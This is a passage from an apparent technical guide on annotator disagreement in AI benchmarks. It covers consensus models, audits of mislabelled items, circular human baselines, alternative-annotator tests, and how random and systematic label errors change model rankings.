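The 97% figure also depends on annotators making their mistakes independently, which they don't do when they belong to groups that read remarks differently. For example, ten annotators might label 100 remarks. All ten recognise 50 plain requests and 30 plain expressions of concern. On the other 20 remarks, which are indirect, six annotators always hear a request and four always hear concern.

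Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority label, so it labels all 20 indirect remarks as requests. It estimates that the six never make mistakes and that the four miss 20 of the 70 requests, or 29%. Because the six have never called a plain expression of concern a request, the method gives almost no chance that all six would do so at once. It therefore puts the final probability that each indirect remark is a request close to 100%, even though four people in ten consistently hear something else.

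That would be right if the four annotators were bad at recognising requests. But if they grew up where people ask for things directly, the method has counted a difference in manners as error, and the certainty of its estimate is unjustified. Adding annotators in the same proportions makes the estimate even more certain. The votes are the same in both situations, so the builder needs other evidence, such as the annotators' reasons, to tell which is true.

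### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask members of a community about its customs without knowing the answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder addressed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), which introduced cultural consensus theory. The theory estimates how much each person knows from how often people agree, and checks whether they all seem to share one set of answers.

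Suppose each question has *L* options. Person *i* knows the shared answer with probability *D<sub>i</sub>*, called their competence, and otherwise guesses evenly. Two people match if both know the answer. If either of them is guessing, they match one time in *L*. The probability of a match is therefore

*m<sub>ij</sub>* = *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>*) / *L*

Rearranging this removes the effect of guessing:

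*D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>* = (*L* × *m<sub>ij</sub>* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

Suppose that, on questions with two options, the first and second of three people give the same answer 86% of the time, the first and third 72.5%, and the second and third 70%. The formula gives products of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. We can then estimate the first person's competence, or how often they know the answer, without an answer key. It is √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9, and dividing the first two products by 0.9 gives 0.8 for the second person and 0.5 for the third.

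With more people, there are more products than competences, so one set of competences may not fit all the products. Researchers check the fit by putting each pair's corrected agreement into a square table and calculating its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each independent dimension accounts for. If everybody shares one answer key, a single dimension should account for most of it. By convention, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and nobody should have a negative competence.

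The next table applies this test to the ten annotators above, for different shares of remarks on which the six disagree with the four. We assume that each annotator would always label the same remark the same way.

| Remarks that divide the groups | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

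The original example, where the two groups disagree on 20% of the remarks, passes the test easily. The six annotators in one group would have a competence of about 0.94 and the four in the other about 0.83, which suggests that all ten share one answer key and some are slightly weaker annotators. A dataset with enough plain remarks can pass even when the groups split completely on the indirect ones, so passing is weak evidence about any particular item.

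Testing only the 20 indirect remarks reveals the split through the competences rather than the ratio. The two groups disagree on all 20, so one dimension accounts for all the variation and the second eigenvalue is zero. But the four have a competence of −1, which can't be a probability of knowing the answer. A builder should therefore run the test separately on contested items and check the competences as well as the ratio.

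Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used different statistics to ask whether the VariErr annotators shared one truth. They analysed what made annotators accept or reject one another's explanations. They reasoned that if there is one truth, most of the variation in these judgements should come from some items being harder than others, whereas if people hold different truths, it should come mainly from who wrote the explanation and from particular pairs of people who see things alike.

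| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the person judging was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better. These figures don't clearly show this, because items account for four times as much variation as pairings, and writers account for almost none. Judges' strictness accounts for the most variation, but a strict judge may read an item the same way as a lenient one and expect a better explanation. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own explanations, so part of the pairing effect may come from people approving their own work. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people might agree regularly because they learned the same shortcut.

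Another result from Chew and colleagues is better evidence for second readings. The odds that annotators would reject their own earlier label were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on others. If disagreement on ambiguous items came mostly from slips, we would expect annotators to reject more of their labels there. However, the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, so the result may partly follow from how they defined ambiguity.

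### Using models to find suspect labels

A builder who can't afford more human judgements can look for labels that contradict strong language models' answers. Land and Bikel (2026) did this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using 114 models' answers to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and choices between chatbot answers.

Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test-takers together with the properties of the questions. Land and Bikel used a version with four properties per item:

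P(model's answer matches the gold label) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the probability is near *c* for very weak models and approaches *d* for very strong ones. On a hard item with a correct label, *d* should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will answer it correctly. If the label is wrong, stronger models should match it less often.

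Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flagged the item if fixing *d* at 0 explained the answers better. They flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they could analyse. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and then classify items as mislabelled, correctly labelled or subjective. "Subjective" meant that both answers were acceptable by some legitimate standard.

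By this measure, 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. When Land and Bikel left out the subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them gave 91.5%, so most of the information comes from strong models' answers differing from the label. The method also needs many models, since precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% to 71% with only seven.

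GPT-5.4 separated the mislabelled items from the subjective ones, which the formula doesn't do. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items by hand, they found that the model sometimes gave a justification for the gold label where "subjective" would have been more accurate. Subjective items tended to rank lower, but a low rank could equally mean a less obvious mistake.

None of the seven benchmarks tests implied meaning, where models' shared habits could cause more trouble. If models favor a literal reading more as they get stronger, and most people reject that reading, the formula will flag a good label as a mistake. Land and Bikel found a similar pattern in a set of expert science questions, where weak models guessed and strong ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. Strong models might also converge on the minority reading of a remark that divides people 60 to 40, which wouldn't make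 the majority's label an error.

Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a queue for review. In VariErr, four annotators give reasons and judge one another's, which takes about 20 minutes per item. At that rate, the 874 flagged items would take about 290 hours and the whole collection about 7,000.

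## Measuring the human baseline that models are compared with

Most builders report a human baseline, which is people's score on the benchmark, so that readers can compare a model's score with it. The cheapest way to get one is to reuse the annotators' votes and count how often each person matched the gold label. But those votes also determined the gold label, so this method partly compares the annotators with themselves.

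### Scoring people against their own votes

If four of five annotators hear "Don't you feel cold?" as a request, the five people score 80% on average against the resulting gold label. They would also have scored 80% if four of them had chosen the protest about cruelty. Under a four-of-five rule, the annotators average either 80% or 100% on every item that remains, so over the whole benchmark:

average annotator score = 80% + 20% × (share of items with a unanimous vote)

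This average can't fall below 80%, however hard the items are. Five annotators choosing at random among five options would score 81% on the few items that passed the filter by luck. A new person choosing at random would score 20% on the same items.

### Where DRInQ's 88% probably comes from

Arai and Ren report a human average of 88% on DRInQ's 400 hard items in their results table, but 89% in the text. They don't explain the calculation or mention any new annotators. They recruited 78 people, of whom 62 checked items and 16 wrote scenes, which seems to leave nobody for a separate baseline. If they scored the original votes, 88% means about 40% of the hard items had a unanimous vote.

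The table gives the human average as 0.88 ± 0.10. Both numbers are what we would expect if the baseline is just the average share of votes for the gold label. If 40% of items have a vote share of 1 and the rest have 0.8, the mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation across items is 0.2 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.098, or about 0.10. This isn't proof, because the scores of individual annotators could happen to vary by the same amount.

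The same votes can give a less circular figure if we score each person only on items where the other four annotators all agreed, because those items would have passed the filter whatever that person chose. Suppose that 40 of 100 items were unanimous and 60 had 4–1 votes. Each unanimous item gives five tests, one per annotator, and all five annotators pass. Each 4–1 item gives one test, which the dissenter fails. People therefore pass 200 of 260 tests, or 77%. If 89% of votes matched the majority, instead of the 88% in this example, the figure would be 80%.

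The best model on the hard items, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, so its 21-point deficit relative to humans may be closer to ten points. This comparison is still rough, because the human score of 77% gives more weight to unanimous items, on which o3 may also have done better. Collecting one new vote on each of the 400 items, spread over many people, would measure human accuracy directly to within about four or five points.

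### Recalculating CEI's baseline

Chun and colleagues report that CEI's students matched the gold label 61% of the time. This figure follows from how the students' votes split. All three students matched the label in the 43 unanimous scenes (129 matches), and two matched it in the 163 two-to-one scenes (326 matches). In the 94 scenes where all three differed, a reviewer chose the label, and one student matched it if the reviewer picked one of their three answers. If the reviewer always did so, these scenes add 94 matches, for a total of 549 out of 900, or 61.0%. The average reported for individual students is 60.9%, about one match fewer.

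Three students choosing at random among the eight emotions would score about 45% by this method, while a model choosing at random would score 12.5%. The students would seem far better than any of the models.

When Chun and colleagues compare people with models, they mostly use a different figure, 54%, which they call "human majority agreement". This is the share of scenes (163 of 300) on which the students split two to one. It doesn't measure accuracy, and because it excludes unanimous scenes, it would have been zero if the students had all agreed on every scene.

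A better comparison leaves one student out and checks that student's answer against those of the other two. The other two agree in 292 of the 900 cases, and the student matches them in 129 of those, or 44%. In the remaining cases, the other two disagree, so there is no single label. If we choose one of their answers at random, the student's score over all 900 cases is 32.4%, the same as the rate at which any two students agree.

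| Comparison | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Students against the gold label | 61% | Their own votes helped choose the label |
| Share of two-to-one scenes | 54% | Not an accuracy |
| One student against two others who agree | 44% | Covers only the clearer cases |
| One student against one other | 32% | A single vote is an unreliable target |
| Best model against the gold label | 25% | Nearly a third of the labels had no majority |

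Chun and colleagues ran seven models in about February 2026. The best was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. The others included Claude Sonnet 4.5 (19%), GPT-5-mini (19%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13%). Much newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

The gold label usually combines several votes, so a new student would probably match it somewhat more often than the 32% rate for matching a single classmate. Llama-3.1-70B probably did worse than a new student would have, but by closer to 10 points than the 29 that Chun and colleagues report. They released the models' answers and the individual votes, so anyone can score the models and the students against the same votes.

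The models also lost points for formatting. Chun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their software couldn't extract an emotion from it, which happened with 28% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. GPT-5-mini got about 26% of its readable answers right. When the prompt asked it to reason in steps first, all its answers were readable and it scored 24%. The students chose from a list on a screen, so they couldn't lose points this way.

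### Using fresh annotators

The simplest way to avoid circularity is to test people who did not help choose the labels. Brglez and Vintar did this in 2025 for SloPragEval, the larger of their two Slovene benchmarks. It has 300 questions, and its answer key comes from the benchmark they adapted. Their volunteers completed 57 sets of 50 questions, which gave at least six answers to every question.

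Brglez and Vintar calculated the baseline in two ways. The average volunteer matched the key on 84% of their 50 questions. They also combined the answers into six complete sets, as if six people had each taken the whole test, and these averaged 85% on the 240 questions reserved for testing models. Two versions of GPT-5 scored between 81% and 83% on those questions, depending on the version and the language of the prompt. With 240 questions, a score in this range has a margin of error of about five points, so the test doesn't show a clear difference between GPT-5 and the volunteers.

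The volunteers' answers also help check the answer key. They matched it on over 90% of literal remarks but on only about two-thirds of remarks that express something obscurely. GPT-5 also scored about two-thirds on the obscure remarks. If the people and the model tend to choose the same "wrong" option, the key may be wrong, but if their errors are scattered, the remarks may just be hard to understand. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so builders should publish how many people chose each option.

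A fresh baseline still depends on who takes the test. People who answer 50 questions without pay are probably more patient than the average crowd worker, and 22 of the 79 volunteers didn't return a complete set of answers. Brglez and Vintar also corrected some wording after volunteers pointed out problems, so a few people may have answered slightly worse versions of the questions than the models did.

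### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that a model can match people more often than people match each other. Researchers often assume otherwise. Richie and colleagues trace this assumption through research papers, university lectures and social media, and describe how it can waste money. One team built a new dataset of word similarities partly because models had already reached the level of human agreement on the older ones.

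Suppose that each remark has two possible readings and that 75% of people choose the more popular one. Two people agree if both choose the popular reading or both choose the other, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A model that always chooses the popular reading matches a randomly chosen person 75% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of people choose the popular reading, the model's advantage is

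*p* − (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*)

Suppose a share *p* of people choose the more common of two labels. For any *p* between one half and 1, a model that always gives that label will match a randomly chosen person more often than two people match each other. The model's lead is largest when *p* is 75%, at 12.5 points. The gap is wider in CEI, where a model that always gave the gold label would match 61% of the students' votes, although the students matched each other only 32% of the time.

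Richie and colleagues tested the idea with simulated annotators who labelled items as positive or negative. The probability of a positive label depended on a number attached to each item, so the same annotator could label similar items differently. Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels and predicted the test labels. Over 100 runs, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Its average F-score against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators, and Cohen's kappa was about 0.35, compared with 0.16.

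The model did better because it always gave the likelier label, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one. It often still did better when Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, but it could fall behind when the annotators used information it didn't have. A language model that can't follow the social situation in a scene is at a similar disadvantage, so models can exceed human agreement but won't necessarily. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores above the agreement between annotators.

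### Scores above the human average

A model can score higher than the average person without understanding anything that most people miss. Suppose again that 75% of people choose the popular reading, and that the gold label is the majority vote of five annotators. The popular reading wins that vote 90% of the time, so a model that always chooses it scores 90%, while the average new annotator scores 70%.

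A human average of 70% could come from two different kinds of group. In one, everyone is somewhat inconsistent and scores around 70%. In the other, three-quarters of people always choose the popular reading and score 90%, like the model, while the rest always choose the other reading and score 10%. In the second group, the model's lead over the average comes entirely from people who interpret the remarks differently. Builders should therefore report the distribution of individual scores as well as the average.

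On contested items, even a very good reader can't score much above the level of agreement. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) puts the expected accuracy at 60%, for people and models alike, when each label has only a 60% chance of being right. The chance of scoring over 80% on 100 or more such items is close to zero. In the experiments, models outperformed people on items with uncertain labels but were quite weak compared with people on items with clear ones. A higher score on contested items is therefore poor evidence of expertise, and a builder who wants to claim that a model understands people better than people do should look at the clear items first.

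### When a model can replace an annotator

Researchers also compare models with people to decide whether a model can do some of the annotating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that doesn't need a gold label. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items, and the test checks whether the model agrees with the group about as well as the group's individual members do.

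Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label 100 remarks. We first leave Ana out and compare her labels and the model's with Ben's and Cleo's. Ana or the model wins a remark by matching more of those two annotators. If the model wins on 15 remarks, Ana wins on 20 and they tie on 65, then the model did at least as well as Ana on 80 remarks, and she did at least as well on 85. Calderon and colleagues call these shares, 0.80 and 0.85, the advantage probabilities.

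A model costs much less than a person, so the test allows it to be slightly worse. The researcher chooses a margin *ε* and uses a *t*-test to check whether

model's advantage probability > annotator's advantage probability − *ε*

Calderon and colleagues set the margin *ε* at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. In our example, the model is only 0.05 behind Ana. The 100 remarks are enough to establish that its true deficit is within a margin of 0.2 (*p* ≈ 0.006), but too few to establish that it is within 0.1 (*p* ≈ 0.20).

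We then repeat the comparison for Ben and Cleo and adjust the results for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators, here two of the three. With the margin for experts, it can pass while being somewhat worse than each of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and at least one model passed on nine of them. With a margin of 0.2, the best models usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and with 0.1 they typically needed 100 to 150. On three datasets, the best model failed regardless of the number of items.

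One of the datasets resembles CEI in how much people disagree. Annotators chose among 16 types of relationship between two words, and any two of them agreed 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of items, but the annotators did little better by the same standard. The model succeeded against half of them and passed the test. However, high disagreement generally makes the test harder to pass, because it is difficult to tell whether the model or an annotator agrees better with a group whose members disagree.

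Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal model under this test always gives the majority vote. Such a model does at least as well as every annotator on every item. The test therefore rewards following the majority, which also lets a model exceed the human average, and gives no credit for recognising a remark's good second reading.

### Replacing one vote at a time

The original test is designed for a small group of people who all label the same items. CEI's design fits within each type of scene, since the same three students labelled all 60. DRInQ's doesn't, because its 62 annotators shared the items between them. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, describe a version that works with different annotators on each item and doesn't need to know who cast which vote. It measures what happens to agreement when the model takes one person's place:

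1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original set.
2. Draw three human votes for each sampled item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three votes on each item with the model's answer and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed one, then add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result at the fifth percentile is above zero.

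If the human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so replacing a person with the model can lower alpha to about 0.34 at most. Because the last step uses a percentile, the model must stay within the margin in about 95% of the samples, not just on average.

In simulations with known true labels, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the human annotators when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of less accurate models. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. With prompts that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model raised the agreement.

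One of the datasets consists of pictures with known correct category labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but pictures of cats and lorries, unlike most implied meanings, have answers that don't depend on who is judging them.

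The results varied more on EPIC, the collection of possibly ironic exchanges from five countries. Alpha among the human annotators was 0.20. It rose to 0.24 when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's vote replaced one human vote, and fell to −0.06 when the replacement came from the much smaller Gemma-3-4B.

When people hardly agree, a model that answers at random can pass the test, because it can't lower the agreement much. In the simulations, this happened only when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. CEI as a whole just meets that threshold, with a kappa of 0.21, but its scenes of mixed signals (0.16) and deflection (0.06) don't.

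A builder should also run the test before filtering the items. A four-of-five rule keeps items on which those particular annotators happened to agree, so replacing one of their votes with an outsider's would tend to lower agreement, even if the outsider were another person from the same pool. The model would then fail partly because its vote, unlike the annotators' votes, wasn't used to select the items.

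Omar and colleagues also simulated a pool with two groups of annotators with different correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. If most annotators interpret "Don't you feel cold?" as a request, a model that labels it as concern could fail because it disagrees with the majority, as would people who interpret it the same way. To preserve such differences, Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model separately within each group. This requires at least three votes per item from every group, but EPIC has only about one per item from each country.

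## Working out how much disagreement the scores can bear

A consensus benchmark almost certainly contains some label errors. Random errors lower the scores of good models and narrow the gaps between them. Systematic errors can do more harm because they can let a worse model outscore a better one.

### Random label errors

Suppose that a share *e* of the labels are wrong, that each item has *k* options, and that a model picks the right reading with probability *a*. If the errors are random, a wrong label is equally likely to fall on any of the other options, and so is a wrong answer from the model. The model can then match the label in two ways. It can pick the right reading when the label is also right, or it can pick a wrong reading when the label is wrong and happen to land on the same one, which has a chance of 1 in *k* − 1. Adding the two gives

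observed score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/(*k* − 1)

With an error rate of 10% and five options, a model whose true accuracy is 80% scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1/4 = 72.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 75% scores 68.1%. Their gap has shrunk from 5 points to 4.4. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives the general rule:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1))

In this example the factor is 0.875. The better model is still ahead, but the smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. The number of items needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the builder needs about 30% more items to be equally confident of the order.

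A perfect model would score only 90% on this benchmark. A model that scores more than 90% must have matched some of the wrong labels.

The assumption that wrong answers spread evenly over the other options is doubtful for implied meaning, because annotators and models that miss the most popular reading will often choose the same second reading. If all the wrong labels and wrong answers fall on one alternative, the item behaves as if it had two options, and the factor drops to 1 − 2*e*, or 0.8. The two models then score 74% and 70%. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same factor for two-option items, written as 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of correct labels.

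### Errors that follow a pattern

A more general formula covers errors of any kind. On the mislabelled items, let *t* be the share on which a model picks the true reading and *w* the share on which it picks the wrong gold label. The model loses a point each time it picks the true reading and gains one each time it repeats the error, so

observed score = true score + *e*(*w* − *t*)

Suppose the annotators take indirect remarks too literally, and as a result 100 of 1,000 items have the wrong label. Model A doesn't make this mistake and is right on 80% of all items. Model B is right on 75%. The table shows how B's score changes with how often it takes indirect remarks too literally, with its true accuracy held at 75%.

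| Model | True readings chosen on the 100 items | Wrong labels matched on the 100 items | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 72.5% |
| B, no slant | 75 | 6 | 68.1% |
| B, some slant | 60 | 35 | 72.5% |
| B, strong slant | 40 | 55 | 76.5% |

B gains a point on every item where it repeats the annotators' mistake. With some slant it ties with A, and with a strong slant it scores 4 points higher, although it is really 5 points worse. If the same annotators labelled 10,000 items with the same habit, the wrong ranking would only look more certain. Reidsma and Carletta's simulations of annotators who overused one label produced inflated scores in the same way.

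It also matters which items the errors fall on. As Dorner and Hardt point out, an item on which two models give the same answer can't affect the gap between them, whatever its label. Suppose that, on two-option items, A alone is right on 10% of the benchmark and B alone on 5%. If 30% of the labels are wrong in the first group and 5% in the second, the expected gap is

10 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = −0.5 points

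B comes out slightly ahead, although these errors amount to only about 3% of the benchmark.

In the worst case, every error falls on an item where A is right and B has chosen the same wrong reading as the label. A loses a point and B gains one for each such error, so the observed gap can differ from the true gap by at most 2*e*. If one model leads by more than twice the error rate, label errors can't have reversed the order, whatever their pattern. For smaller leads, the builder needs to know something about the pattern.

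### Hard items hidden among the agreed ones

Builders rarely know their error rate, but they can estimate how many contested items remain among those their annotators agreed on. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) divides items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin. Any item that annotators disagree on is therefore hard, but they also agree on some hard items by chance, and those are hidden among the easy ones.

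Suppose two annotators label 1,000 two-option items and agree on 900. The 100 disagreements are all hard items. Annotators who guess at random on hard items agree half the time, so about 100 more hard items are probably hidden among the 900. Allowing for chance variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put the upper limit at 125 with 95% confidence, or nearly 14% of the agreed items. Kappa in this example is 0.8, which many researchers would take as a sign of good data. The dataset's builder could accept only 33 disagreements, for a kappa of 0.93, to be equally confident that hard items make up no more than 5% of the agreed set.

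Adding annotators helps because a larger group is less likely to agree by chance on a hard item. If 200 of the 1,000 items are hard, a third annotator would probably reduce the agreed items to 850, of which at most 7.7% would be hard items agreed on by chance. If five annotators are unanimous on only 660 of 1,000 items, that share is no more than 5%, although kappa would probably be about 0.64.

The hidden items limit what a builder can conclude from a small lead. Suppose two systems do equally well on the easy items and guess on the 125 hard ones. On half of the hard items, one system matches the label and the other doesn't, and which one matches is random. The difference between their totals then has a standard deviation of √(125/2) = 7.9 answers. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use a very cautious bound of 4.5 standard deviations, under which a lead of up to 35 answers, or 3.9% of the 900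 items, could be luck. The normal approximation, which they recommend for larger numbers of hard items, gives a limit of two standard deviations, or 16 answers (1.8 percentage points), and is reasonable with 125 hard items.

The same reasoning applies to DRInQ if 80.8% is its pass rate, which would mean the four-of-five filter removed about 195 items. A remark that divides people evenly between two readings passes this filter 37.5% of the time. If all 195 removed items were of this kind, there would have been 312 such items before filtering. About 117 would remain among the 819 that passed, or 14%, and guessing on them could give one model a lead of up to 1.9 points over another. The estimate of 117 is probably too high, because some of the removed items will have been clear ones that failed through careless votes, and others may have divided people among more than two readings.

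The coin-flip model suits annotators who are torn between two readings. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman mention that in their work on metaphor, some annotators withdrew labels when they saw the texts again after four to eight weeks. The model suits confident annotators less well. If the same two people label every item and both grew up hearing indirect remarks as requests, they will agree on all the remarks that divide the wider population. Their agreement would then suggest there are no hard items.

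In a later study, the same researchers measured how many hard items a real benchmark contained. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010), in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, collected 20 votes on each of 800 items from a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They shuffled the votes on each item into two sets of ten, used one set to fit a model and the other to check it. A model with two types of item fitted badly, while a model with three fitted both sets:

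| Type of item | Number | Chance that an annotator says "follows" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly doesn't follow | 343 | 20% |
| Hard | 159 | 55% |
| Clearly follows | 298 | 89% |

About a fifth of the items were therefore close to a coin flip for these annotators. The fit was still acceptable with as few as about 110 hard items. A smooth range of difficulty might have fitted the votes too, so the boundary between hard and clear items is somewhat arbitrary.

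The result is surprising because experts had already filtered this benchmark, removing about 400 items that they disagreed on or that one of the organisers considered controversial. One of the remaining items describes a man who sobbed loudly as he was charged with killing his three-year-old son. The experts said it follows that he killed him, but many of the crowd workers had reservations. Two or three computational linguists with the same training may agree with each other more than other readers do.

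The crowd's votes were not entirely stable either. The researchers had originally collected them in two batches, with the same instructions and pay, and a model that fitted one batch failed on the other. They suspect that different people were working at different times of day. Estimates of how many items are hard, and which ones, therefore depend on the pool of people who voted.

### More items or more votes per item

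To reduce these problems, a builder can buy more votes for each item or spread the votes over more items. For ranking two models on two-option items, Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, it is best to collect one vote each on as many items as possible. A search of nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller budgets.

Suppose a builder can collect at most 5,000 votes, each vote is right 80% of the time, and the two models give different answers on 20% of items. The better model's true lead is 5 points.

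| | 1,000 items, five votes each | 5,000 items, one vote each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 94% | 80% |
| Expected gap | 4.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |

The single votes produce far worse labels and a smaller gap, but that gap is nearly five standard deviations from zero instead of about three. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of items, so the builder gains more from extra items than from cleaner labels.

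The proof assumes that most of the pool would choose the correct label on every item and that errors don't favour the worse model, and these conditions matter for implied meaning. It also ignores the cost of writing items, which is considerable when each one needs a carefully built scene. Dorner and Hardt recommend several votes per item for estimating a model's accuracy rather than its rank, and advise collecting them on a small sample first to find problems with the task. A filter like DRInQ's also needs at least two votes per item, because a builder can't identify contested items from single votes.

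Other researchers have come to favour more votes per item. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, extra votes were the better choice for distance scores but not for counts of wins, because a small change in an item's average rating always changes a distance but seldom changes which model was closer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to categories in *Forest vs Tree*. For every dataset they tried, a total of 1,000 votes or fewer was enough to tell two simulated models apart on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten votes per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two members of the team, Korn and Welty (2026), advise using more items to see whether a model matches the majority vote and more votes per item to capture the range of opinion.

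Both sets of simulations treated each vote as if it came from a new person, but an unusually strict annotator affects every item they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, published in May 2026, measured how much this matters using DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. The researchers resampled the ratings in two ways. One method kept each sampled person's ratings together, so a strict person stayed strict on every conversation. The other sampled people separately for each conversation, which did not preserve individual habits.

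The researchers then compared two simulated models. One gave answers drawn from the same human ratings, and the other did the same but with 30% of its answers changed at random. With 5,000 votes, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.045 when the researchers tracked the annotators and 0.019 when they didn't. Both are below the usual limit of 0.05, but ignoring the annotators' habits more than halved the *p*-value. With 20% of answers changed, the accuracy test never reached significance when they tracked the annotators, even with 50,000 votes, but 25,000 votes were enough when they didn't.

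These simulated gaps are large by leaderboard standards. In the 5,000-vote test, the two models' accuracies differed by about 15 points. The best number of votes per item for measuring accuracy also varied, from 40 on DICES to one on a collection of social media comments. Extra votes help partly because of how the models are simulated. Each model gives as many answers to an item as there are annotators, so its most common answer becomes steadier as annotators are added. A real model that gives one fixed answer to each DRInQ item wouldn't benefit in this way.

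Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommended the opposite in a study of machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for every document. They then simulated smaller evaluations by sampling from these ratings, and checked how often a repeat evaluation would put the systems in the same order, counting only pairs that had differed significantly the first time. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

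The answers differ partly because the ratings are used differently. The translators scored each system's output directly, and the ranking depended only on the average over all documents, so a harsh judgement of one document could cancel a lenient judgement of another. But when a score measures the distance between a model's answers and the spread of human opinion on each item, a poor estimate of that spread adds error to every item's score.

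Riley and colleagues also had each translator rate all the systems' versions of a document, so a strict translator marked down every system alike and had little effect on the ranking. For English–German, this roughly doubled the ranking's stability compared with random assignment. The raters were experienced professionals, so a second opinion probably added less than it would have with crowd workers. The researchers warn that their advice may not suit non-experts, and with only three ratings per document, they could not test the effect of ten or 25.

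A consensus benchmark scored by accuracy is closer to the translation study in one respect, since it ranks models by an average over items and applies the same labels to every model. But a habit that many annotators share doesn't cancel out in the average, and it raises the score of any model that shares it. Spreading the votes over more people guards against one person's quirks but not against a habit of the whole pool. CEI used only three students for each type of scene, so it is exposed to both problems.

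### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

The effect of real label errors on rankings has varied a great deal. The best-known early study is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). It used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, then showed flagged items to five crowd workers each. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, rising to about 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

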